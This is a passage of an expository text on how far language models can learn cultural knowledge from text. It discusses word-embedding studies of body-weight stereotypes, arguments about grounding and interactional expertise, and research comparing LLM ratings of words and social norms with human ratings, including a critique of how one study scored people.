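To test whether the network had learned to treat a word as feminine or masculine, the researchers built a direction in the vector space. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" removes most of what the two words share, such as referring to adult humans, and leaves mainly gender. A single pair also leaves some accidental differences, so the researchers subtracted the average vector of many masculine words from the average vector of many feminine words.

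The following vectors are made up and have three numbers instead of 500.

| Word | Made-up vector |
|---|---|
| she | (5, 1, 3) |
| he | (1, 4, 2) |
| woman | (6, 2, 2) |
| man | (2, 5, 3) |
| slender | (2, 1, 2) |
| burly | (1, 2, 2) |

Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (4, −3, 1), and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (4, −3, −1). The gender direction is the average of these two differences, (4, −3, 0), in which the third numbers cancel out. Averaging the female words and the male words separately, then subtracting, gives the same result. The direction has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, and "slender" and "burly" both have length 3.

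To project a word onto the direction, we calculate the cosine between the two, which is the sum of the products divided by the product of the lengths:

slender: (2 × 4 + 1 × (−3) + 2 × 0) / (3 × 5) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

burly: (1 × 4 + 2 × (−3) + 2 × 0) / (3 × 5) = −2/15 ≈ −0.13

In this invented example, "slender" leans feminine and "burly" leans slightly masculine. The real method also scales every vector to length 1, a step omitted here to keep the arithmetic easy.

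Arseniev-Koehler and Foster built three more dimensions in this way, for morality, health and social class. They took the words at the ends of the morality dimension, such as "saintly" and "sin", from a published list of terms for purity and impurity. For health and class, they drew up their own lists with the help of a thesaurus. They left out words about body weight because including them would have made the results circular.

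### What the network learned about body weight

The table shows where four of the words ended up. "Mixed" means the result varied between networks trained on different samples of the articles.

| Word | Gender | Morality | Health | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obese | feminine | immoral | unhealthy | low |
| slender | feminine | moral | healthy | high |
| thin | feminine | immoral | mixed | mixed |
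| bulimia | feminine | immoral | unhealthy | low |

Nearly all the words for heaviness followed the same pattern as "obese", while "muscular" and "burly" were masculine. A dictionary may well omit the difference between "slender", which is a compliment, and "thin", which may suggest illness or hunger. The nearest neighbours of "slim" included "blond", those of "physically fit" included "competent" and "open minded", and those of "obesity epidemic" included "economic crisis".

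Some of Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's results have simpler explanations than a schema about fat people. They point out that "diet", "exercise", "healthy" and "unhealthy" were all feminine too, so "obese" may be feminine mainly because articles about bodies and health tend to be about women.

They also found that the morality and health dimensions overlap, with a cosine of 0.55, and took this as a sign that the two meanings of fatness reinforce each other. Their choice of words probably produced part of the overlap. "Filthy" helps define both the immoral end of one dimension and the unhealthy end of the other, and the immoral words also include "sick" and "contagious". A word that often appears in articles about disease would therefore lean towards immorality on this measure even if no journalist passed judgement. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a broader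 list of moral terms, which makes it less likely that these words explain all of the overlap.

In the network, words for eating disorders leaned towards low status, which is harder to reconcile with earlier research that found news stories associate anorexia with high social status. The researchers suggest that this is because articles about health often discuss its cost. If so, the network has learned which topics appear together, and its position for "bulimia" is weak evidence of what readers assume about a person who has it.

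### Checks on the results

To check whether the dimensions measured what their names suggest, the researchers tested them on words not used to build them, such as "landlady" and "strongman" for gender. The dimensions classified 92% to 98% of these words correctly. The researchers then trained 25 more networks, each on a random 90% of the articles, and accepted a finding only if it held in all of them. By this stricter standard, the dimensions still classified 83% to 93% of the new words correctly. Any two samples share about 90% of their articles, so this check rules out results that depend on a few articles, but not a slant in the newspaper as a whole. An existing word2vec model trained on Google News, which draws on many outlets, gave broadly the same results.

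As a further check, the researchers trained a classifier to separate the two groups of words that define each dimension. For body-weight words, it agreed with the other methods on morality, health and class but disagreed on gender. They suspected that words like "he" and "machismo" were too obviously gendered to teach the classifier subtler cases. They removed some of these words and added others such as "independent" and "dependent", and the results then agreed. The explanation is plausible, but changing the words after an unwelcome result weakens the agreement as evidence, so the gender findings are less secure than the others.

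Arseniev-Koehler and Foster did not compare the network's associations for body weight with data from people, which is the most important gap in their work. They rely on other studies for the general claim that embeddings match human associations.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) had earlier used the same kind of dimension to study gender, class and race in *The Geometry of Culture*. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, such as a steak, on scales from 0 to 100, for instance from very feminine to very masculine. They then compared the average ratings with the items' positions in four sets of embeddings. The correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender and from 0.40 to 0.60 for class. For race they ranged from 0.17 in a model trained on books to 0.70 in one trained on news. What a network can learn about a culture therefore depends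 on both the subject and the text.

The embeddings also reproduced people's mistakes. African American musicians in Detroit helped create techno, but both survey respondents and the embeddings associated it with white people.

The survey asked for considered ratings, which belong to declarative culture, the kind people can put into words. A 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and colleagues provides better evidence on automatic associations. They found that embeddings match the results of Implicit Association Tests, which infer associations from how quickly people sort words.

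### From word2vec to current models

Word2vec gives each word a single vector. In the *New York Times* articles, "fat" mostly referred to a nutrient, so its vector revealed little about bodies. Current language models adjust a word's vector to the surrounding text, so they can separate the two meanings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) review research that extends the method of *The Geometry of Culture* to such models. They argue that researchers can now measure culture as a space of meanings, through which each person's experience traces a path.

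Some of the research they review asked language models to answer surveys as people with particular characteristics, such as income, race and party. The models' answers captured more than 80% of the variance in the responses of real people with those characteristics. In a 2024 study, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans used OpenAI's GPT-3 to predict what Republicans and Democrats would say about Covid-19 vaccine mandates. The model could not have copied these opinions, because its training text predated the pandemic. It may have extended older arguments about vaccines and government power to the new case, but a person with a schema for partisan politics would do much the same.

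Guilbeault and colleagues make a narrower claim about what goes on inside the models. They consider the evidence mixed on whether language models replicate human thinking step by step, but value them for capturing patterns across large groups. The models are worse at reproducing differences between individuals, although prompts that convey a particular group's culture help. This matters because people share schemas only in part. A model could describe the typical American view of marriage very well and still miss how the husband who talked about building differed from the one who talked about travel.

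### Whether a model uses what it has learned

This research shows that text contains cultural patterns that a program can learn without instruction. It is less clear how many of these patterns go unstated. Articles about obesity openly describe it as unhealthy and more common among the poor, so the network could have learned both associations from explicit statements. Morality is a better candidate for an unstated assumption, since a newspaper would seldom call fat people immoral. But a sentence denying that obesity is a moral failing contains nearly the same words as one asserting it, and word2vec can barely tell them apart. Someone who reads whole interviews, as Quinn did, can tell whether a speaker relies on an idea or mentions it only to reject it.

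Arseniev-Koehler and Foster distinguish schemas, which are in people's heads, from frames, their term for structures of meaning in the text. They acknowledge that a learner with no previous schemas may learn something close to the frames. Word2vec is such a learner, so its associations may be closer to the newspaper's frames than to any reader's schemas.

Word2vec uses its associations only to guess missing words. A feminine position for "obese" means that the word shifts the network's guesses slightly, as replacing "he" with "she" would. People use their schemas about weight in many other situations, such as meeting a stranger or interviewing someone for a job.

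Even with words, the network differs from people. It put "overweight" close to "underweight", with a cosine of 0.65, because the two have almost everything in common. People pay more attention to the one feature that separates them. Like the room network, word2vec cannot represent order, because it averages the words in the context.

Current language models do take account of order, but a researcher may find a pattern in a model's internal numbers that has no effect on what the model writes. One way to check is to change the numbers along the direction of the pattern and see whether the output changes. Guilbeault and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that did this and shifted the perspective from which a model wrote, which is good evidence that the model uses the pattern. However, the researcher still chooses the perspective in these experiments.

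A 2025 study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan comes closer to showing automatic use. They measured stereotypes about gender and age in large collections of text, images and video, and found that these stereotypes predicted biases in how language models wrote and evaluated CVs. A request to evaluate a CV need not mention any stereotype, so the model may have applied one without being asked to, as a person might. However, the study compares outcomes, and a model could reach the same bias as a person through a different process.

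## What experience may add to text

Word2vec placed "slender" close to words of praise after training only on text. The journalists who wrote that text had met many slender people, and had also gone hungry, stood too close to strangers and annoyed other people by talking loudly. They may never have written down some of what they learned from these experiences. If so, a system trained only on text would lack part of a culture, however much text it was trained on. An anthropologist and two linguists have given different reasons for thinking so. Two sociologists have argued, against a long tradition, that a person can come to understand a practice from talk alone.

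### Bloch's case for learning by doing

In *Language, Anthropology and Cognitive Science* (1991), the anthropologist Maurice Bloch criticised his colleagues for assuming that people's knowledge of their culture resembles language. He gave the example of farmers he had lived among in Madagascar, who clear patches of forest to grow crops. To choose a patch, a farmer has to weigh the vegetation, slope, soil and water together, yet the farmers could do it in seconds. Bloch thought nobody could work through so many considerations that quickly in sentences, one after another.

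Bloch also used the example of learning to drive. A learner may begin with spoken instructions, but an experienced driver changes gear while talking about something else. Bloch argued that practice turns the knowledge into a different form, rather than only speeding up the instructions. He compared this form to the networks of simple units that Strauss and Quinn also used.

Bloch argued from such cases that people perform familiar tasks too fast, and take in too much at once, to be reasoning in sentences. In his view, most everyday cultural knowledge is used this way, so it does not have the structure of sentences, and people learn it mainly by watching, imitating and joining in. They have to convert it into words to explain it to an anthropologist, and the explanation may differ a good deal from the knowledge they use. He therefore told anthropologists to take part in what people do and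 to distrust neat accounts of it.

The claim about speed is persuasive, but the argument is weaker where it moves from how people hold knowledge to how they can acquire it. Word2vec learned from sentences but stored lists of numbers. The driver in Bloch's own example also started with words. Knowledge that is not like a sentence can therefore come from sentences, at least in part.

Bloch's point about explanations still holds despite this objection. A farmer who recommends a patch of land may mention the slope and leave out a dozen other things that influenced the choice. No learner can recover from text what left no trace in it. The format in which people hold knowledge in their heads does not determine whether a given piece of culture left such a trace, so each piece has to be considered separately.

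### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument about machines in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

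The octopus does well as long as the two are chatting. When A invents a catapult for coconuts and asks B to build one and report back, the octopus can only send something that sounds right, since it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

The argument depends on two definitions. The *form* of language is anything observable in it, such as marks on a page or pulses in a cable. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and what people intend to communicate with them:

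M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with an intent. These intents usually concern something outside language, such as a coconut. A system trained only on form is given E but never I. Bender and Koller add that E alone doesn't show which intents belong to which expressions, and conclude that such a system cannot learn M. They limit this conclusion to training on form alone and allow that other kinds of data could change it.

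The argument depends mostly on the added premise. People arrange their words partly according to what happens to them, so the patterns in their messages carry some information about the world. Bears appear in text with running, climbing and fear because of what bears do. The octopus also listened to only two people, whereas a language model learns from millions, many of whom have written about bears. A current model can give sensible advice about fending off a bear. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice shows only a good command of form, but the dispute then becomes much like the one over Searle's room.

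Bender and Koller explain that the octopus succeeds at chat because such exchanges serve mainly a social purpose and need little connection to the speakers' physical surroundings. Greetings, apologies and polite refusals are themselves cultural practices, and A and B carry them out entirely through messages on the cable. The octopus has therefore seen every apology they have made to each other, but it has never seen physical objects such as coconuts. The thought experiment gives more reason to doubt a model's knowledge of physical objects, such as catapults, than its knowledge of manners.

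### Learning a practice from talk

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans study a kind of learner who is in some ways like the octopus. In the 1990s, Collins began spending long periods with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. He never did their work, but after some years he could argue with them about it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise. They call the ability to do the work itself contributory expertise.

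In an argument with Collins in 2000, Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, defended his plan to build detectors four kilometres long. He said a 40-metre prototype had already got its noise down to almost the level required, and the extra length would make up the difference. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the detector. It had not, but the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether this change could produce noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it could, but considered such noise a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins probably could not have come up with that question from a clear textbook alone.

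Bloch and Collins agree that much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words, but disagree about what talk can transmit. Collins and Evans regard speaking a language as a practice in its own right, full of tacit knowledge about what matters, what is doubtful and what nobody would bother to ask. A newcomer can absorb this knowledge through long immersion. Part of the explanation in *Interactional Imogen* (Collins 2020) is that people can glean practical understanding from how words and silences relate to each other in a community's talk. Quinn inferred Americans' assumptions about marriage in a similar way.

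Collins and Evans's claim covers only the understanding that shows in conversation and in judgements about a practice, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. In their account, someone who has never held a racket can learn the language of tennis from a group, but the group can't develop that language unless some of its members play. They suspect that the language would decline or become distorted if the players stopped talking.

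Collins first developed the idea in a dispute with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had answered Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but had learned to speak fluently through conversation. Dreyfus thought a sports coach needed to have played at a high level. Collins replied that managers, coaches and colleagues with different specialities constantly make sound judgements about work they can't do, and that a society with a division of labour could not function otherwise.

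### The imitation game

Collins and Evans tested the idea with the imitation game, the forerunner of Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge asks open-ended questions of two people, one who belongs to a particular group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't identify the pretender, the pretender has learned to talk as the group does.

Their first experiments of this kind, which began in 2004, involved colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note by ear. A colour-blind person spends a lifetime among people who talk about red and green, but most people seldom hear those with perfect pitch discuss what they perceive. If exposure to talk is what matters, colour-blind people should be hard to detect and people without perfect pitch should be easy to detect. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the 2006 paper on these tests, reports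 this pattern. Judges could not distinguish people who knew a group's talk well from full members of the group, but they could detect those who did not.

Collins then took the test, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist, and passed. The conditions favoured him because the organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and edited the answers to remove signs of style. The result shows that he could discuss the substance of the physics, which was what the test was meant to establish, but freer questioning would have exposed him quickly.

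Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from an early age, expecting to find the point where talk was no longer enough. They write that they were "genuinely surprised" not to find it. They had already proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, that in any test using language alone, someone with only interactional expertise can in principle do as well as a practitioner.

This hypothesis is hard to refute, because someone who fails the test may have had too little exposure to the talk, and someone who passes may have learned something from watching. The sociologist Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more physical exposure to a practice understood it better, but Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more of the talk. The game's format also favours their side because it measures understanding through conversation. Dreyfus could accept every result and still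 say that the colour-blind pretender doesn't know what red looks like. But the games undermine the view that someone without the experience must eventually say something that gives them away.

### What Collins says about computers

A language model has taken in more language than any person, but Collins does not conclude that it must have interactional expertise in almost everything. In the 1990s he accepted Lenat's point about Madeleine, but by 2020 he considered his agreement too hasty. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, surrounded by talk, and never learn to converse. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and speech. She also had a sense of up and down, front and back, and movement, which a computer without sensors lacks. Collins leaves open whether a machine needs any of this. He thinks immersion in talk might be enough to socialise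 a machine if engineers could build one that worked sufficiently like a human brain.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) give a more practical reason for doubt: models have access to the wrong language. Their evidence includes an earlier study in which Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that challenged the standard design of detectors. The paper looked professional and was by a physics professor, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they considered that type of argument long dead. They had learned to make such judgements largely through conversation within a small group that outsiders can't easily join.

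Another of their examples is an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser would fail. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept one wire short. This turned out to be essential because a long wire has too much inductance, a resistance to rapid changes in current. Scientists learned the arrangement through talk and example before anyone explained it in writing.

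Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach the physicists' verdict on the fringe paper from written sources alone, for example because hardly anyone cites the journal. They also expect models to learn from speech soon. They think this would help only if the exposure were structured like human socialisation, in which a person first learns the ways of a whole society, then of a profession, then of a small group within it.

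Their argument applies unevenly to culture. Strangers often argue in public about norms such as how to behave in a library. But when a village's language has little writing, or people pass on a custom only at home, a model may lack both discussion of the practices and experience of them. Its mistakes would then be weak evidence about whether having a body matters.

### Where models and people rate words alike

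If text leaves out bodily experience, a model should know more about some aspects of a word than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked four models to rate English words that people had already rated for two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. They used 5,553 words from the first collection and 4,442 from the second. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, in versions from 2023 and early 2024.

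The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not involve particular senses or movements. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, including touch, taste and sensations inside the body. The other five covered actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or torso. When given the original instructions for the sense and action ratings, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how "human beings" experience each thing.

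GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. Because people also disagree with one another, the researchers checked whether a model resembled an individual person less than two people resembled each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of such a gap.

| Model | Seven non-sensorimotor dimensions | Six sensory dimensions | Five motor dimensions |
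|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also calculated the distances between words within each group of dimensions and compared the order of those distances for models and people. As an invented example, suppose a person rates smell and taste from 0 to 5 and gives pasta 3 and 5, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 5 and 0. Plotted as points on a graph, pasta is 1 unit from noodles and √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4, from roses. A model that gave pasta 4 and 4, noodles 1 and 4, and roses 4 and 2 would put pasta 3 units from noodles and only 2 from roses. Its individual ratings may look reasonable, but they place pasta closer to a flower than to another food.

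On this measure, both companies' models matched people much less well on motor dimensions than on non-sensorimotor ones. Google's models did about as badly on sensory dimensions as on motor ones, with a drop of roughly two and a half standard deviations, but OpenAI's models dropped only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The motor weakness is therefore a firmer result than the sensory weakness, which depends heavily on the model.

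Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may rarely describe in words how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. More text or better descriptions could solve the first problem but not the second. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. They also test declarative knowledge, since the model has to report what people experience, and it could do this well without having anything like the experience. A low score may mean only that people seldom discuss how much they use their torso.

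### What people born blind know

Comparing people blind from birth with sighted people is another way to separate language from visual experience. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour.

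The blind participants' difficulty with colour is puzzling if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. The pattern of errors suggested that the blind participants were inferring an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Knowing that an animal is a mammal, for instance, is a good reason to think it has fur, but its colour is harder to infer from its kind.

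A second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, found the same division within knowledge of colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. The researchers concluded that language aligns people's general theories better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

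People born blind often understand the patterns behind colour without knowing the particular facts, unlike the guidebook visitor in Iran, who knows a fact but not the pattern behind it. Language can evidently convey structure to someone who lacks the relevant sense, which counts against the idea that text yields only trivia.

The case of people born blind shows that a person can do without one source of experience when they have many others, but it does not show that text is enough for a machine. People born blind can hear, move and touch things, such as an animal's fur. They learn language from others who answer their questions and correct them, and they know from their own lives what it is to perceive something. A model trained only on text has none of these sources of experience.

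### Noise, distance and touch

Many norms combine an expectation with a bodily feeling. People complain in advice columns and novels about strangers who stand too close, but they seldom say how close that is. A model trained on text could therefore learn the expectation but have only a vague idea of the distance. It would also lack the discomfort that makes a person step back before thinking.

In a written test, the writer has usually already made the judgments that depend on the senses. Anyone who writes that a passenger is "talking loudly" on a train has heard or imagined the talking and judged its volume, so the model only has to know what people think of loud talking. This may be part of the reason language models can predict Americans' ratings of 555 everyday scenarios so well. On an actual train, someone has to decide what counts as loud, given the hour, the noise of the carriage and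 how full it is.

Images and video can supply some of what text leaves out, such as how far apart people stand and who touches whom. In the word-rating study, GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had not. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on the dimensions that people's ratings link to vision. The strength of this link explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not account for all of the improvement. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. If it matches GPT-4 on the visual dimensions in particular, better training on text can produce much of the same gain.

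A model that takes in images also does not necessarily see as people do. Guilbeault and colleagues cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which vision models that had learned to classify images failed to learn colour, or judged the similarity of colours in ways that differ systematically from human perception. They think it remains open whether learning from statistical patterns can ever be enough. If it can, they argue, models should improve in areas like smell and movement as developers add suitable data. If it can't, those areas should remain hard to improve. A 2026 study they cite supports the first possibility, because information about the chemical composition of molecules improved language models' predictions about smell.

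Guilbeault and colleagues describe another 2026 study, in which the images people produced when imagining a concept revealed similarities and differences between cultures that text did not. Video might do the same for norms, especially where it captures reactions, such as a frown or a step backwards, that help to distinguish improper behaviour from behaviour that is only unusual. Touch is harder to learn about from video, because a film of a handshake shows how long it lasts but gives only indirect signs of how firm it is.

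## Predicting what one society finds appropriate

Much of the behaviour that everyday norms govern, such as laughing on a bus or flirting at a job interview, is easy to describe in a few words, though the firmness of a handshake is not. In 2025, four researchers in Sweden tested whether language models could estimate how appropriate Americans find such behaviour. The models' estimates were closer to the average American rating than nearly all individual Americans' own ratings were. The way the researchers scored people partly explains this result, and a later experiment with the same scenarios gives a fairer comparison.

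### The 555 scenarios

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Pontus Strimling, Simon Karlsson, Irina Vartanova and Kimmo Eriksson, uses ratings from a January 2023 survey of 555 people in the United States. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were balanced by gender, age, political views and level of education.

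The survey paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, a method that the psychologists Price and Bouffard introduced in 1974. The behaviours ranged from drinking water and waving to a friend to cursing, spitting and fighting. The situations included a bus, a church, a job interview, the movies and one's own room. Each of the 555 participants rated 50 scenarios, covering ten behaviours in five situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The consensus for each scenario was the average of about 40 ratings.

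The researchers asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario on the same scale, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals without comment. To rule out odd readings, they explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They gave each model each scenario five times and averaged its answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 between 5 and 13 May 2025. OpenAI retired that model in the summer, and between 10 and 15 August the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

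### What the models scored

The researchers used two measures of accuracy. Explained variance, or R², is the square of the correlation between a model's estimates and people's average ratings. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the consensus:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |estimate − consensus|

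They also calculated this error for every participant, using the participant's own ratings as the estimates, and counted how many participants each model beat. Participants could choose only whole numbers, so a model that can answer 6.4 has an advantage when the average is 6.4. They therefore repeated the comparison with the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | R² (decimals) | Error, decimals | People beaten, decimals | Error, whole numbers | People beaten, whole numbers |
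|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 0.95 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 98.7% |

Using whole-number predictions, GPT-4.5 beat all but two of the 555 participants. The study's abstract makes GPT-4.5's lead over the other models look larger than it was, because it compares GPT-4.5's result using decimals with the other models' results using whole numbers. The results were nearly the same when the researchers compared each participant with the models on only the scenarios that participant had rated.

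GPT-5 had the highest R² but a larger error than GPT-4.5, which is possible because R² ignores some kinds of error. A model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would have an R² of 1 but a mean absolute error of 1. GPT-5 was therefore slightly better at predicting which scenarios people find more appropriate than others, while GPT-4.5 was better at predicting the ratings themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated certain values unusually often, such as 1.25, 4.25 and 7.85.

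Some of the variance is easy to explain. People disapprove of fighting almost everywhere and accept drinking water almost everywhere, so a model could predict many of the differences between scenarios using only how people regard each behaviour in general. Praying aloud is harder to predict because its appropriateness depends so much on whether the person is in a church or a bar. Strimling and colleagues do not report how much of the variance comes from such combinations of behaviour and setting.

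### Agreement as a measure of knowledge

Scoring people by their distance from the average assumes that someone who agrees with the group knows its norms well. Anthropologists had already worked out when this assumption is justified. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) addressed how to tell which informants are knowledgeable when they disagree and the anthropologist does not know the right answers, the same problem that Redfield and Lewis's conflicting accounts of Tepoztlán had raised.

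Part of the answer came from James Boster, who had walked Aguaruna people in the Amazon through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. Some people agreed with the rest of the group much more than others did, and when he repeated the test, they were also the most likely to give the same answers as before. Boster inferred that they knew more about manioc and that the others were partly guessing.

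Romney and colleagues turned this inference into a mathematical model. Suppose each question has L possible answers, one of which is correct in the culture. Person *i* knows the answer with probability Dᵢ, called the person's cultural competence, and otherwise guesses at random. Two people can then give the same answer in several ways. Both may know it, which has the probability DᵢDⱼ. One may know it while the other guesses correctly, or neither may know it and they happen to make the same guess. Adding up these probabilities gives a simple formula:

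P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

The more two people know, the more often they will agree. The formula can also be turned around to work out competence from agreement. If M is the proportion of questions on which two people gave the same answer, then:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1)/(L − 1)

One pair gives only the product of two people's competences, but three people form three pairs, which is enough to find each person's competence. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl answer a list of true-or-false questions, so that L is 2. Ana and Ben agree on 86% of them, Ana and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 70%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Ana's competence squared is 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is then 0.8 and Carl's is 0.5. This calculation needs no answer key, and we can then work out the key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

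Romney and colleagues checked the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competence they calculated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on the last because most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. In this respect the method suits norms better than facts, since a norm exists only because people share it, and it is harder to see how a consensus about one could be wrong.

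The model suits them less well in another respect, because it assumes that everyone shares one answer key and that people disagree only because some don't know it. Romney and colleagues warn that the questions must concern shared beliefs, "not idiosyncratic preferences". If one American rates cursing in a bar 3 and another rates it 7, both may know what Americans think of it and differ only in how much cursing they tolerate.

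Researchers can test whether people's answers fit the assumption. Roughly, one pattern of agreement should account for several times as much of the data as any other. In the students' answers, it accounted for five times as much as the next largest pattern. Later versions of the method can handle ratings on a scale. Strimling and colleagues do not report such a test for the 555 scenarios.

A population may also be split. *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge* (Gatewood, 2012) lists several patterns of agreement, including expertise that varies by degrees and subcultures that differ from each other. Suppose that half of a country rates praying aloud on a bus 8 and the other half rates it 2. Measured against the average of 5, a model that answers 5 has no error and every person is off by three points, even though nobody in the country thinks 5 is the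 right answer.

Gatewood also points out that consensus analysis developed almost independently of research like Quinn's on marriage. Consensus analysis measures how widely people share their answers, not the assumptions behind those answers. We cannot tell from a good score on such a measure whether a person or a model holds a norm as a fact or as a schema.

### Opinions compared with estimates

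People in the survey rated how appropriate they found each scenario, whereas the models estimated the average rating. This difference greatly affects the comparison. Suppose that ten people rate a scenario 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 5, and the ratings differ from it by 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the group's mean absolute error is 1.6. But if someone had asked these people to estimate the average, they might all have answered 5 and had no error.

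The ratings in this example have a standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, of 1.9. If ratings follow a bell curve around the average with standard deviation σ, the expected distance of one person's rating from the average is:

σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

For a standard deviation of 2, this is about 1.6. The real ratings scattered by about that much. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32, which measures how uncertain the average of a scenario is. The standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of ratings, and 0.32 × √40 is about 2.0. (If all 555 participants rated 50 scenarios each, there would be 50 ratings per scenario rather than 40, and the standard deviation would be nearly 2.3.)

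Each participant rated 50 scenarios, so luck on single scenarios evens out. If everyone's ratings scattered independently with a standard deviation of 2, about 95% of participants would have an average error between 1.3 and 1.9. Any of the four models would then have a smaller average error than nearly everyone, even if every participant knew every norm perfectly. Real participants' average errors vary more than this, and 4% of participants did better than Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates. People disagree very little about some scenarios, some people's opinions are unusually close to the average, and ratings can't follow a bell curve exactly on a scale that stops at 0 and 9. But the calculation shows that a model can outperform nearly all the participants without having more knowledge of the norms than they do.

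A participant who knew every average and reported it to the nearest whole number would have an error of about 0.25, far below that of any model. A model that estimated the national average perfectly would still miss the survey's figures by about 0.25, because the average of 40 people differs somewhat from the average of all Americans.

Another way to judge the models is by how many people's ratings one would need to average to do equally well. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024) argues that such comparisons were lacking. With a standard deviation of 2 in individual ratings, the average of six or seven randomly chosen participants would be about as close to the consensus as GPT-4.5 was. For Claude Sonnet 4, about four would be enough. That is a good result for a system that costs little to query, but much less startling than a model beating all 555 participants.

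The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, considers the contest "rigged in favor of humans" because the right answer is by definition what people typically say. This is true of people as a group, but an individual loses points for every opinion that differs from the average, even if they know what other people think.

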